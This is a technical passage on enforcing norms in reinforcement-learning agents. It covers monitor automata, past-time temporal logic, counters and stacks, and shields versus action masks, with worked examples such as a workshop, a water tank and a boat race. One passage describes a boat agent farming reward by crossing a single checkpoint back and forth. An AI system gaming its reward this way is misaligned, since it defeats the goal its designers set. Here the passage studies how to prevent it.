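
|S| × |Q₁| × … × |Q_N|

states. With 1,000 environment states and ten norms whose monitors have three states each, this comes to 1,000 × 3¹⁰ = 59,049,000.

Resetting the monitors after violations reduces this number by a factor of about 58, to 1,000 × 2¹⁰ = 1,024,000. A monitor that resets spends no time in its final state, so it has only two live states (states it can occupy between steps), such as *clear* and *owing*. The 2025 definition still includes the final states in the state set, but no transition leads to them, so a learner that adds a row to its table only when it first visits a state will never create rows for them.

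| Norms that need memory | Enlarged states with three monitor states each | Enlarged states with two live states each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 243,000 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 59,049,000 | 1,024,000 |
| 20 | about 3.5 trillion | about 1.05 billion |

Attaching rewards to steps instead of states can reduce the number of states needed. A small example by Thiébaux and colleagues has two states, one where p is false and one where p is true, and gives a reward the first time p becomes true. They attach rewards to states, so their equivalent MDP needs four states, including one for the first time p is true and another for every later time. These two states have the same future. If the agent received the reward on the step into the state, one enlarged state could replace both, leaving three.

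A punctual obligation adds no states to the process. The monitor for ◇(β ∧ ¬α) has an initial state and a final state, and the reset leaves only the initial one, so the number of states is multiplied by one. Exceptions have the same form, and so do contrary-to-duty obligations whose conditions the agent can currently see. If six of the ten norms are punctual and the other four have two live states each, the enlarged process has 1,000 × 2⁴ = 16,000 states.

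The merchant's "pacifist" and "environmentally friendly" norms are all punctual, so they leave the number of states unchanged, and the "early" norm at most doubles it. In the Pac-Man study, the duty to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100 has two live states, and the duty to stop after eating one has at most two. Neufeld and colleagues correctly noted that the state space can grow exponentially with the number of norms, but their norm sets contain at most three norms and enlarge the game's state space at most fourfold. Their results show that agents can learn norms in a large environment, but not how well the method works with many separate memories.

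The amount of experience the agent needs usually becomes a limit before storage does. With five actions, 1,024,000 enlarged states require 5.12 million table entries, or about 41 megabytes at eight bytes each. But the agent has to try each action in each state many times. At 100 visits per entry, the original environment requires 500,000 steps of experience, the version with ten norms requires 512 million, and a version with twenty requires more than 500 billion.

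### Leaving out combinations that never occur

The product is an upper bound, because some combinations of monitor states may be impossible. Suppose a fire alarm triggers ten maintenance obligations, such as staying out of the lifts and keeping the fire doors shut, that last until the all-clear. Each monitor is either *free* or *bound*, so ten monitors could have up to 1,024 combinations. Because the alarm binds them all together and the all-clear frees them all together, only two combinations occur. An environment with 1,000 states then grows to 2,000 enlarged states, rather than the upper bound of 1,024,000.

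This requires the corrected reset for maintenance obligations. Under the published rule, if the agent is in a lift when the alarm sounds, the monitor for lifts goes back to *free* while the other nine become *bound*. If the agent can break any selection of the ten rules on that step, all 1,024 combinations of monitor states become possible. The published rule can therefore make the problem up to 512 times larger, and it also miscounts violations.

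Nobody has to work out the possible combinations in advance. The algorithm of Bacchus and colleagues starts from the initial states and adds an enlarged state only when some action leads to it. Brafman and colleagues considered building the monitors in the same gradual way, but this can produce several equivalent monitor states. Because formulas are usually much smaller than environments, they found it attractive to minimise each monitor first and then generate the combinations during the search. A Q-learner whose table grows as needed automatically generates the combinations as it goes.

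### The least memory that exact tracking needs

Removing impossible combinations and minimising the monitors can only reduce the number of memory states so far. If two histories lead to the same memory state, any continuation changes the memory in the same way after both, so it must receive the same verdict after both. Two histories therefore need different memory states if some continuation breaks the norm after one but not the other. If we group together histories after which every continuation receives the same verdict, the smallest possible number of memory states is the number of groups. This is the Myhill–Nerode theorem of automata theory, versions of which John Myhill and Anil Nerode published in the late 1950s.

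In the workshop, "borrowed a tool" and "borrowed nothing" need separate memory states, because leaving immediately violates the norm only if the agent has borrowed a tool. "Borrowed an hour ago" and "borrowed a minute ago" can share a state, because the same sequences of later actions would violate the norm in either case.

Now suppose the workshop has ten tools, each with its own return norm. Any two different sets of borrowed tools differ in at least one tool, say the saw. An agent that returns every other tool and leaves violates a norm only if it borrowed the saw. A monitor that tracks all ten norms exactly therefore needs a separate memory state for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets.

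Brafman and colleagues proved that if each monitor is minimal and the final states of different monitors remain distinct, no two combinations of monitor states are equivalent, so further minimisation cannot merge any of them. An engineer can add a norm later by minimising its monitor and attaching it to the existing ones. The result applies only to the monitors, however, and taking the environment into account can sometimes reduce the state space further.

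One of these savings appears in an example by Bacchus and colleagues, in which the agent earns a reward if Q is true now and P was true two steps ago. There are four environment states, one for each combination of P and Q. Recording P for the last two steps would give 4 × 4 = 16 enlarged states. But if Q is false now, whether P was true two steps ago no longer matters, so 12 enlarged states are enough.

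The environment can also make some continuations impossible. Suppose someone warns an agent to keep away, and the agent then walks past that person down a corridor in which it cannot turn back. It can never come near the person again, so it no longer matters whether the warning is in force. *Anytime State-Based Solution Methods for Decision Processes with non-Markovian Rewards* (2013) represents each enlarged state as a pair ⟨s, r⟩, where r assigns a reward to every sequence of states that might follow s. A process is "blind minimal" if r covers all imaginable sequences, including impossible ones. In the corridor, its state would still include the warning, which a truly minimal process would drop. Finding the truly minimal process requires looking ahead through the environment. Thiébaux and colleagues settled for blind minimality because their planner was meant to explore only part of the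 state space, and a Q-learner cannot look ahead at all because it has no model of the environment.

### What the limit leaves open

The limit applies to any exact memory, whether an automaton, a set of counters or a neural network. It concerns the number of histories the agent must distinguish, not the space needed to store them. The 1,024 sets of borrowed tools fit into ten bits, one for each tool, and encodings in past-time logic take advantage of this.

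Nor does the agent have to learn everything separately for each memory state. An agent that has learned the layout of the workshop while owing nothing doesn't need to learn it again while owing a hammer. In the notation of Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, with q for the memory state, the transition probabilities separate into two factors:

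P(s′, q′ | s, q, a) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(q′ | s′, q)

QR-Max estimates the two factors separately and reuses what it learns about the environment across all memory states. It extends R-Max, which treats each action in each state as unknown until the agent has tried it a set number of times. If R-Max runs directly on the enlarged states, it may need |S||Q||A|m samples before everything is known, where |Q| is the number of memory states and m is the set number of trials. QR-Max may need |S||A|m_E + |S||Q|m_Q, where m_E and m_Q are the numbers of trials for the environment and the memory. Because the monitors are deterministic, m_Q can be 1.

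With 1,000 environment states, 1,024 memory states, five actions and 100 trials, R-Max needs up to 512 million samples and QR-Max about 1.5 million. These figures are terms in theoretical bounds and do not predict training times. On test maps with various tasks, Trapasso and colleagues found that QR-Max needed 10 to 100 times fewer samples than R-Max and several other algorithms. They tested tasks, not norms, and they expect the memory to have far fewer states than the environment, which is no longer true with ten norms of this kind. QR-Max still stores a value for every combination of environment state, memory state and action, so it reduces the number of samples needed but not the size of the table.

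Neural networks offer another way to avoid learning each combination separately. In the Pac-Man study, the network receives one yes-or-no input for each state of each monitor. Ten monitors with three states each have 59,049 combinations but add only thirty inputs. The network can apply what it learns in one combination to others it has rarely or never encountered, but the equivalence theorem does not guarantee that it will do so correctly.

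Finally, an engineer can give up exactness and merge histories that should get different verdicts. The original workshop formula does this by treating all tools as the same. Its monitor has two live states, compared with 1,024 combinations for ten separate norms.

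## Encoding the memory compactly

How an engineer encodes a monitor's memory affects how much the engineer has to specify, how long each update takes, and what a learning algorithm can carry over from one situation to another. It does not change how many histories the monitor has to distinguish.

### One variable per monitor

An engineer who combines ten three-state monitors into one joint automaton has to generate a row of transitions for each of its 59,049 states. If the monitors stay separate, there are only 30 rows, and each step of a run takes ten small look-ups.

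Keeping the monitors separate also helps a learning algorithm that takes a list of numbers as input. The states are usually one-hot encoded, with one input per possible state, set to 1 for the current state and 0 for the others. Ten separate monitors then need only thirty inputs. Neufeld and colleagues used separate encodings in their 2026 Pac-Man study, giving the neural network these inputs alongside either 83 features of the game or an image of the screen.

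An engineer can leave out some of these inputs without losing information. A monitor that resets is never in its final state between steps, so ten of the thirty inputs are always 0. The other twenty form ten pairs of opposite values, so one input from each pair is enough. A punctual obligation such as the "vegan" norm adds two constants, a 1 for the initial state and a 0 for the final state, which can also be left out.

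### Formulas about the past

Past-time logic, or PPLTL (for "pure-past linear temporal logic"), is a second route to a short list of bits. Its operators refer only to the present and earlier steps:

| Operator | True at a step when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| previous, ⊖φ | a preceding step exists and φ was true there | ⊖ near: the agent was near one step ago |
| since, φ S ψ | ψ is true now or was true earlier, and φ has been true at every step after that, including now | ¬ride S buy: the agent has bought a ticket and has not taken a ride since |
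| once, ◆φ | φ is true now or was true at some earlier step | ◆ warned: someone has warned the agent |

"Once φ" is shorthand for "true since φ", so "previous" and "since" are the only basic operators. A formula applies to the latest step of the trace, and its value can change from one step to the next.

Some rules are much easier to write as past-time formulas. *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, a 2020 survey by De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, gives the example of a passenger who must buy a new ticket before every bus ride. A ride breaks the rule if ¬ride S buy was false on the previous step. A future-time formula needs one clause for the first ride and another for later rides.

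To evaluate "since", the agent does not have to search the past. It can use this rule:

φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true on the previous step.

If ψ is true now, the condition on φ covers no steps, so the formula is true. Otherwise, the last ψ must lie in the past, so the formula is true only if it was true one step ago and φ still holds. On the first step there is no past, so the formula is true only if ψ is.

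The same idea works for a formula of any length. Suppose the agent has stored the truth value of every part of the formula at the last step, and now reads a new set of labels. It works from the smallest parts to the largest:

1. The new labels give the values of the labels themselves.
2. The values of "not" and "and" follow from the new values of their parts.
3. The value of ⊖φ is the stored value of φ.
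4. The value of φ S ψ follows from the rule above.

The agent then replaces the old values with the new ones. *Preemptive Restraining Bolts*, a 2023 workshop paper by Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, proves by induction over these cases that the formula has the same truth value for any two histories with the same stored values and current labels. An update therefore takes time proportional to the length of the formula, however long the run has lasted.

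The stored parts have to include the formula itself. The traces {q}, {p} and { }, {p} end with the same values of p and q, but p S q is true only after the first. If the next step is {p}, p S q stays true for the first trace and false for the second, so the last values of p and q are not enough to evaluate it. In the main text of the workshop paper, the memory holds only "proper" subformulas, which would leave out p S q, but the proof in the appendix and the later conference version both use the full set.

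The agent doesn't need to store the truth value of every subformula of a norm. It needs one bit for each "since" subformula and one for each subformula directly under a "previous", and can recompute the rest. In *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti (2022) use a selection of subformulas in this way so that standard planners can handle goals that depend on history. Their translation lengthens the planning problem's description only polynomially and never constructs an automaton.

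### A deadline norm, step by step

The violation specification for "once warned, keep your distance until told otherwise" is ◇(warned ∧ (¬released U near)). In past-time logic, the engineer can describe the individual steps on which the agent is in breach:

breach = near ∧ (warned ∨ ⊖duty)

duty = ¬released S (warned ∧ ¬released)

The agent is in breach if it is near while someone warns it, or if it is near and the duty was in force after the previous step. The duty is in force if there has been a warning and no release at that step or since. With the rule for "since", the second line becomes

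duty now = ¬released ∧ (warned ∨ duty on the previous step)

so the agent has to store a single bit. On a run of five steps, the values are:

| Step | Labels | Duty from the previous step | Breach | Duty to store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | warned, near | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | near | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | none | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | near, released | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | near | no | no | no |

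If the engineer attaches a penalty to *breach*, the agent receives three penalties for three breaches. The monitor with the published reset would lose the warning at step 1 and penalize the agent only once. The past-time version needs no reset, because *breach* can become false again on the next step and the stored duty does not depend on whether the agent obeyed it.

For the workshop, the corresponding formulas are

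breach = exit ∧ (borrow ∨ ⊖owing)

owing = ¬return S (borrow ∧ ¬return)

Here the obligation still holds after the deadline, which suits a duty like paying an invoice. An agent that leaves with a tool is penalized then and at every later exit until it brings the tool back. For a duty that lapses at its deadline, like delivering a wedding cake, the engineer adds ¬exit to both sides of "since". The bit then returns to "no" at the exit, which is the intended effect of the published reset for achievement obligations.

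### The size of the automaton behind a past-time formula

An engineer can also compile a past-time formula into an ordinary automaton. Each state records which parts of the formula are true, so a formula with n parts gives at most 2ⁿ states. The current state and the new labels determine the next state, so the automaton is deterministic and avoids the second exponential step that an LTLf formula can require. In the survey, De Giacomo and colleagues derive the single-exponential bound from an older theorem about automata that read traces backwards.

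The two logics can express exactly the same rules, but translating an existing LTLf formula automatically may not give the smaller bound, because the best known translations can make the formula triply exponentially longer in the worst case. The engineer therefore has to write the rule in past-time form from the start. This is easy for maintenance and achievement obligations, whose past-time forms are about as long as the originals, but the automata for these norms were small anyway. The exponential advantage matters for long formulas with many nested conditions, and even there it concerns the worst case.

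Some common patterns need care in past-time form. De Giacomo and colleagues list translations for templates from business-process modelling, including "response", which requires every a to be followed by a b. In LTLf this is □(a → ◇b), and in past-time logic it is ¬(¬b S (a ∧ ¬b)), meaning that no a still lacks its b. The past-time formula is false while any a lacks its b, and becomes true again when b occurs. An engineer should therefore test it only at the end of the run, since a penalty at every step where it is false would punish the agent for a duty it still has time to fulfil.

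### Short descriptions of many situations

The rule "the n-th label from the end was an alarm" has a short description but requires the agent to distinguish many situations. In past-time logic, the formula is "alarm" preceded by n − 1 "previous" operators, so for n = 3 it is ⊖⊖alarm. The formula has n parts, so n stored bits are enough, each recording whether one of the last n labels was an alarm. At every new step, the bits shift by one place and the oldest is dropped.

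The smallest deterministic automaton for the same rule has 2ⁿ states. To see why, take two different sequences of n labels. They must differ somewhere, say at the i-th place from the end, where one has an alarm and the other doesn't. After n − i further steps without an alarm, that place is the n-th from the end, and the rule is true of one history and false of the other. Any exact memory therefore has to keep all 2ⁿ sequences apart. (If the penalty depends on the step and not on the state after it, the oldest bit is unnecessary and 2ⁿ⁻¹ states are enough.)

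With n = 20, the formula fits on one line and the memory takes 20 bits, but there are 1,048,576 possible memories. In an environment with 1,000 states and five actions, a Q-table needs about 5.2 billion entries, or 42 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Labeling the memories with 20-bit strings instead of the numbers 1 to 1,048,576 doesn't shrink the table, and the agent must still visit each row separately.

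The environment may limit which memories can occur. If there is never more than one alarm in any 20 steps, only 21 memories are possible: no recent alarm, or one alarm at any of the 20 steps. A table that adds entries only for memories that occur then stays small without any change to the encoding.

A learner that treats the bits as separate inputs can gain much more. Suppose the agent must pause whenever the rule is true, and each pause reduces its reward by 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, an alarm whose pause is due now lowers the value of the situation by 10, and one whose pause is due in ten steps lowers it by about 3.5. If the penalty for each pause doesn't depend on the others, these losses add up, so twenty numbers, one per bit, describe the effect of all 1,048,576 memories, and the agent can learn them from a small sample. But if two pauses close together ruin a batch of work,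 adding the losses gives the wrong value, and the learner has to discover how the bits interact.

Action masks are filters that remove forbidden actions before the agent chooses. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) attaches a past-time formula to each action and allows the action only when its formula is true. Its introduction describes a "linear overhead in the state size", where "state size" means the length of the description of one state, not the number of states. The formal result is that the number of yes-or-no features grows linearly with the length of the formulas, while the number of states grows exponentially. For example, thirty independent stored bits add thirty features and multiply the number of states by up to 2³⁰, or more than a billion. The comparison with earlier masks is still fair, since methods that start from future-time formulas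 can face a doubly exponential number of states. But anyone who trains an agent with a Q-table, as the paper does in one of its tests, has to deal with the exponential growth.

### The same number of bits, far fewer situations

Varricchione and colleagues also point out that the growth may be smaller in practice because some parts of a formula can imply others. An engineer can arrange for this to happen. Take the duty to pay invoices within thirty days, where any payment settles everything outstanding. One way to write it follows each invoice separately:

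u₀ = invoice ∧ ¬pay

uₖ = ¬pay ∧ ⊖uₖ₋₁

The formula uₖ means that an invoice arrived exactly k days ago and is still unpaid. The agent is in breach when u₃₀ is true, so it has to store the values of u₀ to u₂₉. Since an invoice may or may not have arrived on each of those days, all 2³⁰ combinations of truth values are possible.

The alternative changes only the first line:

w₀ = ¬pay S (invoice ∧ ¬pay)

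wₖ = ¬pay ∧ ⊖wₖ₋₁

Now wₖ means that some invoice has been unpaid for at least k days. The agent again stores thirty bits, w₀ to w₂₉, but if one is true, all the earlier ones are too, because an invoice unpaid for at least ten days has also been unpaid for at least nine. The bits can therefore form only 31 patterns, from "nothing owed" to "unpaid for 29 days or more".

Both versions report the first breach on the same day, but the first version penalizes the agent once for every invoice that passes its deadline, while the second penalizes it for every day it is in arrears. If the wording of the law allows either, an engineer should use the second version, even for a learner that observes only the bits.

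### Counters

Some norms depend on how often something has happened, which a counter can store directly. For a norm such as "use the emergency exit at most k times", an ordinary automaton needs k + 1 live states, one for each permitted number of uses. Past-time logic can express the same norm with k bits for "at least once", "at least twice" and so on. Each bit implies the ones before it, so again only k + 1 patterns occur.

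*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to reward machines, finite automata that output rewards and do much the same job as monitors. On each step, the machine reads the labels, its own state and whether each counter is zero. It then moves to a new state and changes each counter by a fixed amount, though no counter can fall below zero. To track a limit of k uses, the machine sets a counter to k at the start of the run and subtracts one for each use, so a use when the counter is already at zero is a breach. Raising the limit from 3 to 300 changes one number in the machine, but the agent must then distinguish 301 situations instead of four.

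The monitor for the workshop norm ignores how many tools the agent has borrowed, and a counter can fix this too. If the machine adds one for each *borrow* and subtracts one for each *return*, it can report a breach whenever the agent leaves with a count above zero. With ten tools there are 11 possible counts, compared with 1,024 possible sets of borrowed tools. Because the count does not show which tools are missing, it suits a norm that treats all tools alike, and an agent that can see what it is carrying or return everything in one place.

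Small changes in a norm's wording also affect how much the agent must remember. "At most three times in a run" needs four memory states, one for each count from zero to three. "At most three times in any 24 steps" also requires the agent to remember when each recent use took place. A compliant agent can have up to three uses in the last 23 steps, which gives 1 + 23 + 253 + 1,771 = 2,048 possible memory states. Merging a few that can no longer lead to a breach would reduce this number only slightly.

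Counters can express rules that no finite automaton can, such as "return as many as you took" with no upper limit on the number taken. With two counters, the machine can in principle carry out any computation that a computer can. But no general algorithm can determine whether such a machine will ever signal a breach, unless runs have a maximum length, in which case a sufficiently large finite automaton could express the same rule.

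Bester and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world where the agent visits one letter a random number of times and must later visit another letter equally often. A single counting machine handled every number, while ordinary reward machines needed a separate machine and a separately trained policy for each. Over 40 trials, the counting agent needed far fewer steps of experience, partly because the comparison required the other agents to start again for each number. In a second task, the agent collected mail, made one coffee for each recipient and delivered both. The counting machine needed three working states regardless of the amount of mail, while the ordinary reward machine needed more states as the amount increased.

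Bester and colleagues conclude that the extra expressive power does not make the automaton more complex. This is true of the machine the engineer writes down, but the agent still learns on combinations of environment state, machine state and counter values. If each counter runs from 0 to 100, a machine with three states and two counters multiplies the number of environment states by up to 3 × 101² = 30,603. As with the stored bits, the counters shorten the description but leave the number of combinations about the same.

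### Stacks

A counter does not record order, which matters if, for example, an agent must close valves in the reverse of the order in which it opened them. A stack, which is a list that can change only at its top, fits this norm well. The monitor adds each valve to the stack when the agent opens it and removes it when the agent closes it. Closing any valve other than the top one is a breach. If the agent can open each of ten valves once, there are 9,864,101 possible stacks, compared with 1,024 possible sets of open valves if order is ignored.

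*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds one stack to a reward machine. The resulting machine can express more than a machine with one counter but less than a machine with two. The engineer can choose how much of the stack the agent sees. If the agent sees the whole stack, the number of situations it has to distinguish can grow exponentially with the length of the run. In a maze where each of 20 steps adds one of four directions to the stack, about 1.5 trillion different stacks are possible over the run. An agent that sees only the top symbol has to distinguish five cases: the four directions and the empty stack.

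Showing the agent only the top of the stack differs from merging monitor states to save memory, because the machine keeps the full stack and still detects every breach. The agent's incomplete view does no harm when the top symbol is all it needs to choose the best action. For example, an operator who wants to obey the norm needs to know only which valve to close next.

A reward-maximising agent, however, may also have to know how much work remains. Suppose the agent loses 1 point of reward for each valve it closes and 5 points in total if it leaves any open. It should then close all the valves if four are open, but leave them open if there are six. An agent that sees only the top valve cannot distinguish these cases. With ten valves, raising the penalty for leaving any open above 10 removes the problem, because closing the top valve is then the right choice however many are open.

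Varricchione and colleagues provide a test for whether the top k symbols are enough. The test involves solving the problem with the whole stack, up to a maximum depth, and checking whether all situations that look the same to the agent have the same value and the same best actions. This is stricter than necessary. In a maze with discounting, a longer way back has a lower value even if the next move is the same, so the test can fail even when a policy based on the top symbol is optimal. A shared best action would be enough for such a policy to exist, but Q-learning is not guaranteed in general to find it, because situations that look the same to the agent may lead to different futures. The test also takes a lot of computation, because it requires solving the large problem that the engineer wanted to avoid.

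Using counters instead doesn't keep the state space small. Varricchione and colleagues use an older proof to show that any counting machine that checks whether a second sequence reverses the first needs exponentially many combinations of counter values. Each possible first sequence requires a different second sequence, so the machine must distinguish between all the possible first sequences, whatever form its memory takes.

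In their experiments, agents that saw only the top symbol usually learned best:

| Test | What the agent had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | Visit one letter as often as another | The top-symbol agent and a counting agent with an improved learning algorithm succeeded. Plain Q-learning with the whole stack or with the counter improved only late in training |
| Maze with one treasure | Find the treasure and retrace the path | The top-symbol agent succeeded in all three mazes, up to 20 × 20. The whole-stack agent succeeded only in the 5 × 5 maze |
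| Maze with several treasures | Retrace several paths, one after another | The top-symbol agent succeeded in both mazes, and the whole-stack agent in neither |
| Moving balls | Touch eight numbered balls, then match whether each number was odd or even, in reverse order | The top-symbol agent succeeded on both maps. On the larger one, a network with its own learned memory never did |

The maze is a poor test of counters in general. The counting agents had to write the path as one large number and could change it only by repeated small additions, so the number of operations at each step grew exponentially, and many episodes probably ran out of time. In the test with the balls, the top symbol gave the agent the answer that the other networks had to work out from experience. This result shows how useful a correct external memory is, but it is weaker evidence about stacks in particular. Varricchione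 and colleagues trained their agents on tasks, not norms, so the tests do not show whether an agent that sees only the top symbol would obey a norm against its own interest.

### Choosing an encoding

| Kind of norm | Suitable encoding | Memories the agent must distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| A punctual obligation, prohibition or exception that depends on visible facts | None | 1 |
| N duties that start and end with separate events | One bit for each duty | 2ᴺ, or fewer if some events coincide |
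| A condition on exactly what happened in the last n steps | Past-time formula with nested "previous" operators | Up to 2ⁿ |
| A time limit of n steps, where only the oldest unfulfilled duty matters | Timer, or a past-time formula with "at least k steps" | n + 1 |
| "At most k times" | Counter | k + 1 |
| "Return as many as you took" | Counter | One more than the largest possible debt |
| "Undo in reverse order" | Stack, with the agent seeing only the top | One more than the number of symbols, if the top is enough |

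For a Q-table, only the last column matters. An engineer who uses one should first look for a wording that needs fewer memories, such as counting days in arrears rather than individual invoices. After that, the engineer can choose whichever encoding is easiest to write and check. For a neural network, the form of the input matters as well. Separate bits suit duties whose effects roughly add up. A counter can be a single number if each further unit has a similar effect. If the last permitted use differs sharply from the ones before it, a bit for "limit reached" makes the difference easier to learn.

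## Choosing between penalties, action masks and correction

Once the agent can remember the past, an engineer must decide how a norm should affect its behaviour. Penalties, as in the normative restraining bolt, leave every action available but reduce the agent's reward when it violates a norm. An action mask removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. A correction lets the agent choose, then replaces a forbidden choice with another action. These methods differ in how much the engineer must know about the environment, how much memory the learner needs, and what happens when every available action breaks a norm.

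### Shields

A shield is a program that blocks any action that could lead to a violation, even one several steps later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Every second, a controller sets the inflow valve to open or closed. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out whatever the controller does. The tank must never overflow or run dry. A history-dependent rule also requires each new valve setting to last at least three seconds, to limit wear.

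The engineer writes the rules as a temporal formula and adds an abstraction, a coarse automaton describing how the water level can change. The abstraction needs no probabilities and can leave out anything irrelevant to the rules, such as the heater's energy use. An algorithm combines the two into a safety game. On each turn, one player, representing the environment, picks any water level the abstraction allows, and the other picks an action. The second player wins by never breaking a rule.

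To solve the game, the algorithm starts with all states in which no rule has been broken. It deletes every state from which the environment can force play out of this set, and repeats this until there are no more to delete. The shield then allows an action only if it leads to one of the remaining states.

For the tank, the reasoning runs backwards from an overflow:

- At 98 litres, with the valve bound to stay open for one more second, the level may reach 100, so this state is lost.
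- At 96 litres, with two seconds left, the level may reach 98 with one second left, so this state is lost too.
- At 94 litres, opening the valve may lead to 96 litres with two seconds left, so the shield forbids opening it.

At 93 litres the level can reach 99 at most, so opening the valve is still safe. By the same reasoning, the controller may close the valve only if the tank holds at least 4 litres. The algorithm found both limits by solving a game with 602 states, so Alshiekh and colleagues did not have to work them out by hand.

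A shield of this kind always permits at least one action, since every remaining state has an action that leads to another remaining state. It blocks an action only if a violation could follow in some environment that fits the abstraction. Both guarantees depend on the abstraction being correct. If the real tank fills faster than the abstraction allows, the game moves to a state that counts as won, and the shield permits every action from then on.

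The guarantees also require a starting point from which the agent can keep obeying the rule. The 2024 merchant cannot avoid the first dangerous area, so no shield can enforce the rule "stay out of danger."

The main drawback of a shield is the size of the automaton for the formula, which can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. Solving the game takes time proportional to the game's size, and the learner may also have to add the shield's state to its own. The doubly exponential size is a worst case, as with the automata for LTLf formulas, and the game in the tank example was small.

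### Pure-past action masks

Varricchione and colleagues avoid solving a game by having the engineer write the conditions for each action directly. Their mask is a pair (L, {φₐ}), where L contains the possible combinations of labels and φₐ is the past-time formula for action a. For the tank, they give two formulas, in which *open* and *close* describe the valve's setting:

φ_open = level ≤ 93 ∧ (close → ⊖close ∧ ⊖⊖close)

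φ_close = level ≥ 4 ∧ (open → ⊖open ∧ ⊖⊖open)

The agent may open the valve if the level is at most 93 litres and the valve is already open or has been closed for three seconds. The second formula mirrors the first.

The mask needs no model of the environment, and its memory is at worst singly exponential in the length of the formulas. Varricchione and colleagues also proved that an agent can still learn the best permitted policy under masking. The argument is the same as for monitors, except that in the enlarged process the agent can choose only permitted actions, and the stored truth values determine which actions those are.

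The proof assumes that at least one action is permitted after every possible history. The tank formulas, taken literally, violate this assumption. Suppose the controller opens the valve at 93 litres and the level rises to 95. The first formula forbids leaving the valve open because the level is above 93, and the second forbids closing it because it has been open for only one second. The same conflict arises if the controller closes the valve at 4 litres and the level falls to 3.

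The limits of 93 and 4 should apply only when the valve changes its setting. A corrected version is

φ_open = (close → level ≤ 93 ∧ ⊖close ∧ ⊖⊖close) ∧ (open → level ≤ 97)

φ_close = (open → level ≥ 4 ∧ ⊖open ∧ ⊖⊖open) ∧ (close → level ≥ 2)

With these formulas, a tank that starts about half full always has a permitted action and never overflows or runs dry.

An engineer who writes a mask has to foresee dead ends that a shield's algorithm would find automatically. Varricchione and colleagues prove that masks can restrict actions in every way that shields can, but their proof builds the mask from a finished shield and lets the formulas refer to the state of the abstraction. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable mask exists, but it doesn't remove the need to look ahead for dead ends.

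Some dead ends reduce the agent's reward without making it break the norm. Suppose a one-way door separates the workshop's tool rack from the exit, and the mask forbids leaving with a borrowed tool. An agent that carries a tool through the door can neither return it nor leave, but it can wait forever without breaking the norm. A shield would not block the door either, because waiting is safe, so the agent has to learn from the lost reward to return the tool first. If the workshop instead forces everyone out at closing time, waiting no longer prevents the violation. A shield whose abstraction includes closing time would then stop an agent from carrying a tool through the door, whereas the designer of a mask would have to anticipate the problem.

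### Obeying a norm without learning on the enlarged state

The theorem guarantees an optimal policy only if the learner observes the mask's memory. The mask can still enforce compliance when the learner does not observe it. Leaving the memory out of the learner's state avoids the state-space explosion but may reduce the reward.

In the original workshop, leaving directly earns 10 and the detour to return a tool earns 8. Suppose a mask records whether the agent owes a tool and blocks leaving directly if it does, but the agent sees only that it is at the exit. The agent can leave directly only in runs without a tool, so its estimate for leaving directly settles at 10 and its estimate for the detour at 8. It therefore leaves directly when the mask allows and makes the detour otherwise, averaging 9, as an agent with memory would. With ten tools and 1,000 environment states, the mask stores ten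 bits, and the agent learns on 1,000 states instead of up to 1,024,000.

This works because the mask controls the only decision that depends on the past. If the path forks before the exit and only one branch passes the tool rack, the agent needs to know at the fork whether it still has to return a tool. Without memory, it either always takes the longer branch past the rack or sometimes reaches the exit and has to turn back. It still obeys the norm, but it gets less reward than it could.

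Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a "post-posed" shield, which corrects the agent's choice afterwards. It works even with an agent that has finished training and does not know about the shield. If the agent is still learning, the engineer has to decide how to score a choice that the shield replaced:

- The agent can credit the rejected choice with the reward for the action that replaced it. In the workshop, "leave" then averages 9, since it earns 10 without a tool and 8 when the shield turns it into a detour. The agent keeps choosing "leave", and the shield handles the rest.
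- The agent can assign a punishment to the rejected choice. "Leave" then averages less than 5, and an agent without memory makes the detour every time, for an average of 8.

In either case, the shield has to stay active after training. The choice of replacement action also matters, because the basic shield substitutes an arbitrary safe action, which could mean waiting at the exit. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore suggest that the agent rank actions and the shield take the first safe one.

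### How masks performed in experiments

Varricchione and colleagues tested their masks in two small environments. The first was a version of the cocktail party from the work on restraining bolts, with four guests on a 5 × 5 grid. A mask blocked one robot from making repeat servings or giving alcohol to minors, while a second robot learned the same rules from a restraining bolt's rewards. Both robots used Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning, in ten runs of 4,000 episodes, with up to 1,000 steps per episode.

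The masked robot learned to complete all four deliveries sooner and reached a higher median reward, which Varricchione and colleagues attribute to it having fewer actions to try. The masked robot committed no violations, while the robot with the bolt committed a median of 164.5. An agent that learns from penalties or missed rewards normally has to break a rule before it can learn not to, so this method is unsuitable where a violation during training would cause real harm. However, this bolt rewarded completed tasks, so the experiment did not compare a mask with well-chosen penalties for violations.

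In the second test, a boat had to sail clockwise around a track with four checkpoints. Each step cost 1 point, and reaching a checkpoint from the correct side earned 3. A boat could therefore gain 1 point every two steps by moving back and forth across a single checkpoint. The mask permitted each move only after certain checkpoints. For example, the boat could move west only if its last checkpoint was the southern or the eastern one:

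φ_west = ¬(north ∨ west) S (south ∨ east)

Over ten runs of 200,000 steps, the median masked Q-learner reached the best possible score for clockwise progress, while the median one without a mask scored 0. But the mask left the boat little to do except sail clockwise, so the result mainly shows that the engineer could specify the right behavior. "Since" in these formulas is also false until the boat has visited one of the named checkpoints, so a boat that starts elsewhere has no permitted move unless the program makes an exception.

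### The normative supervisor

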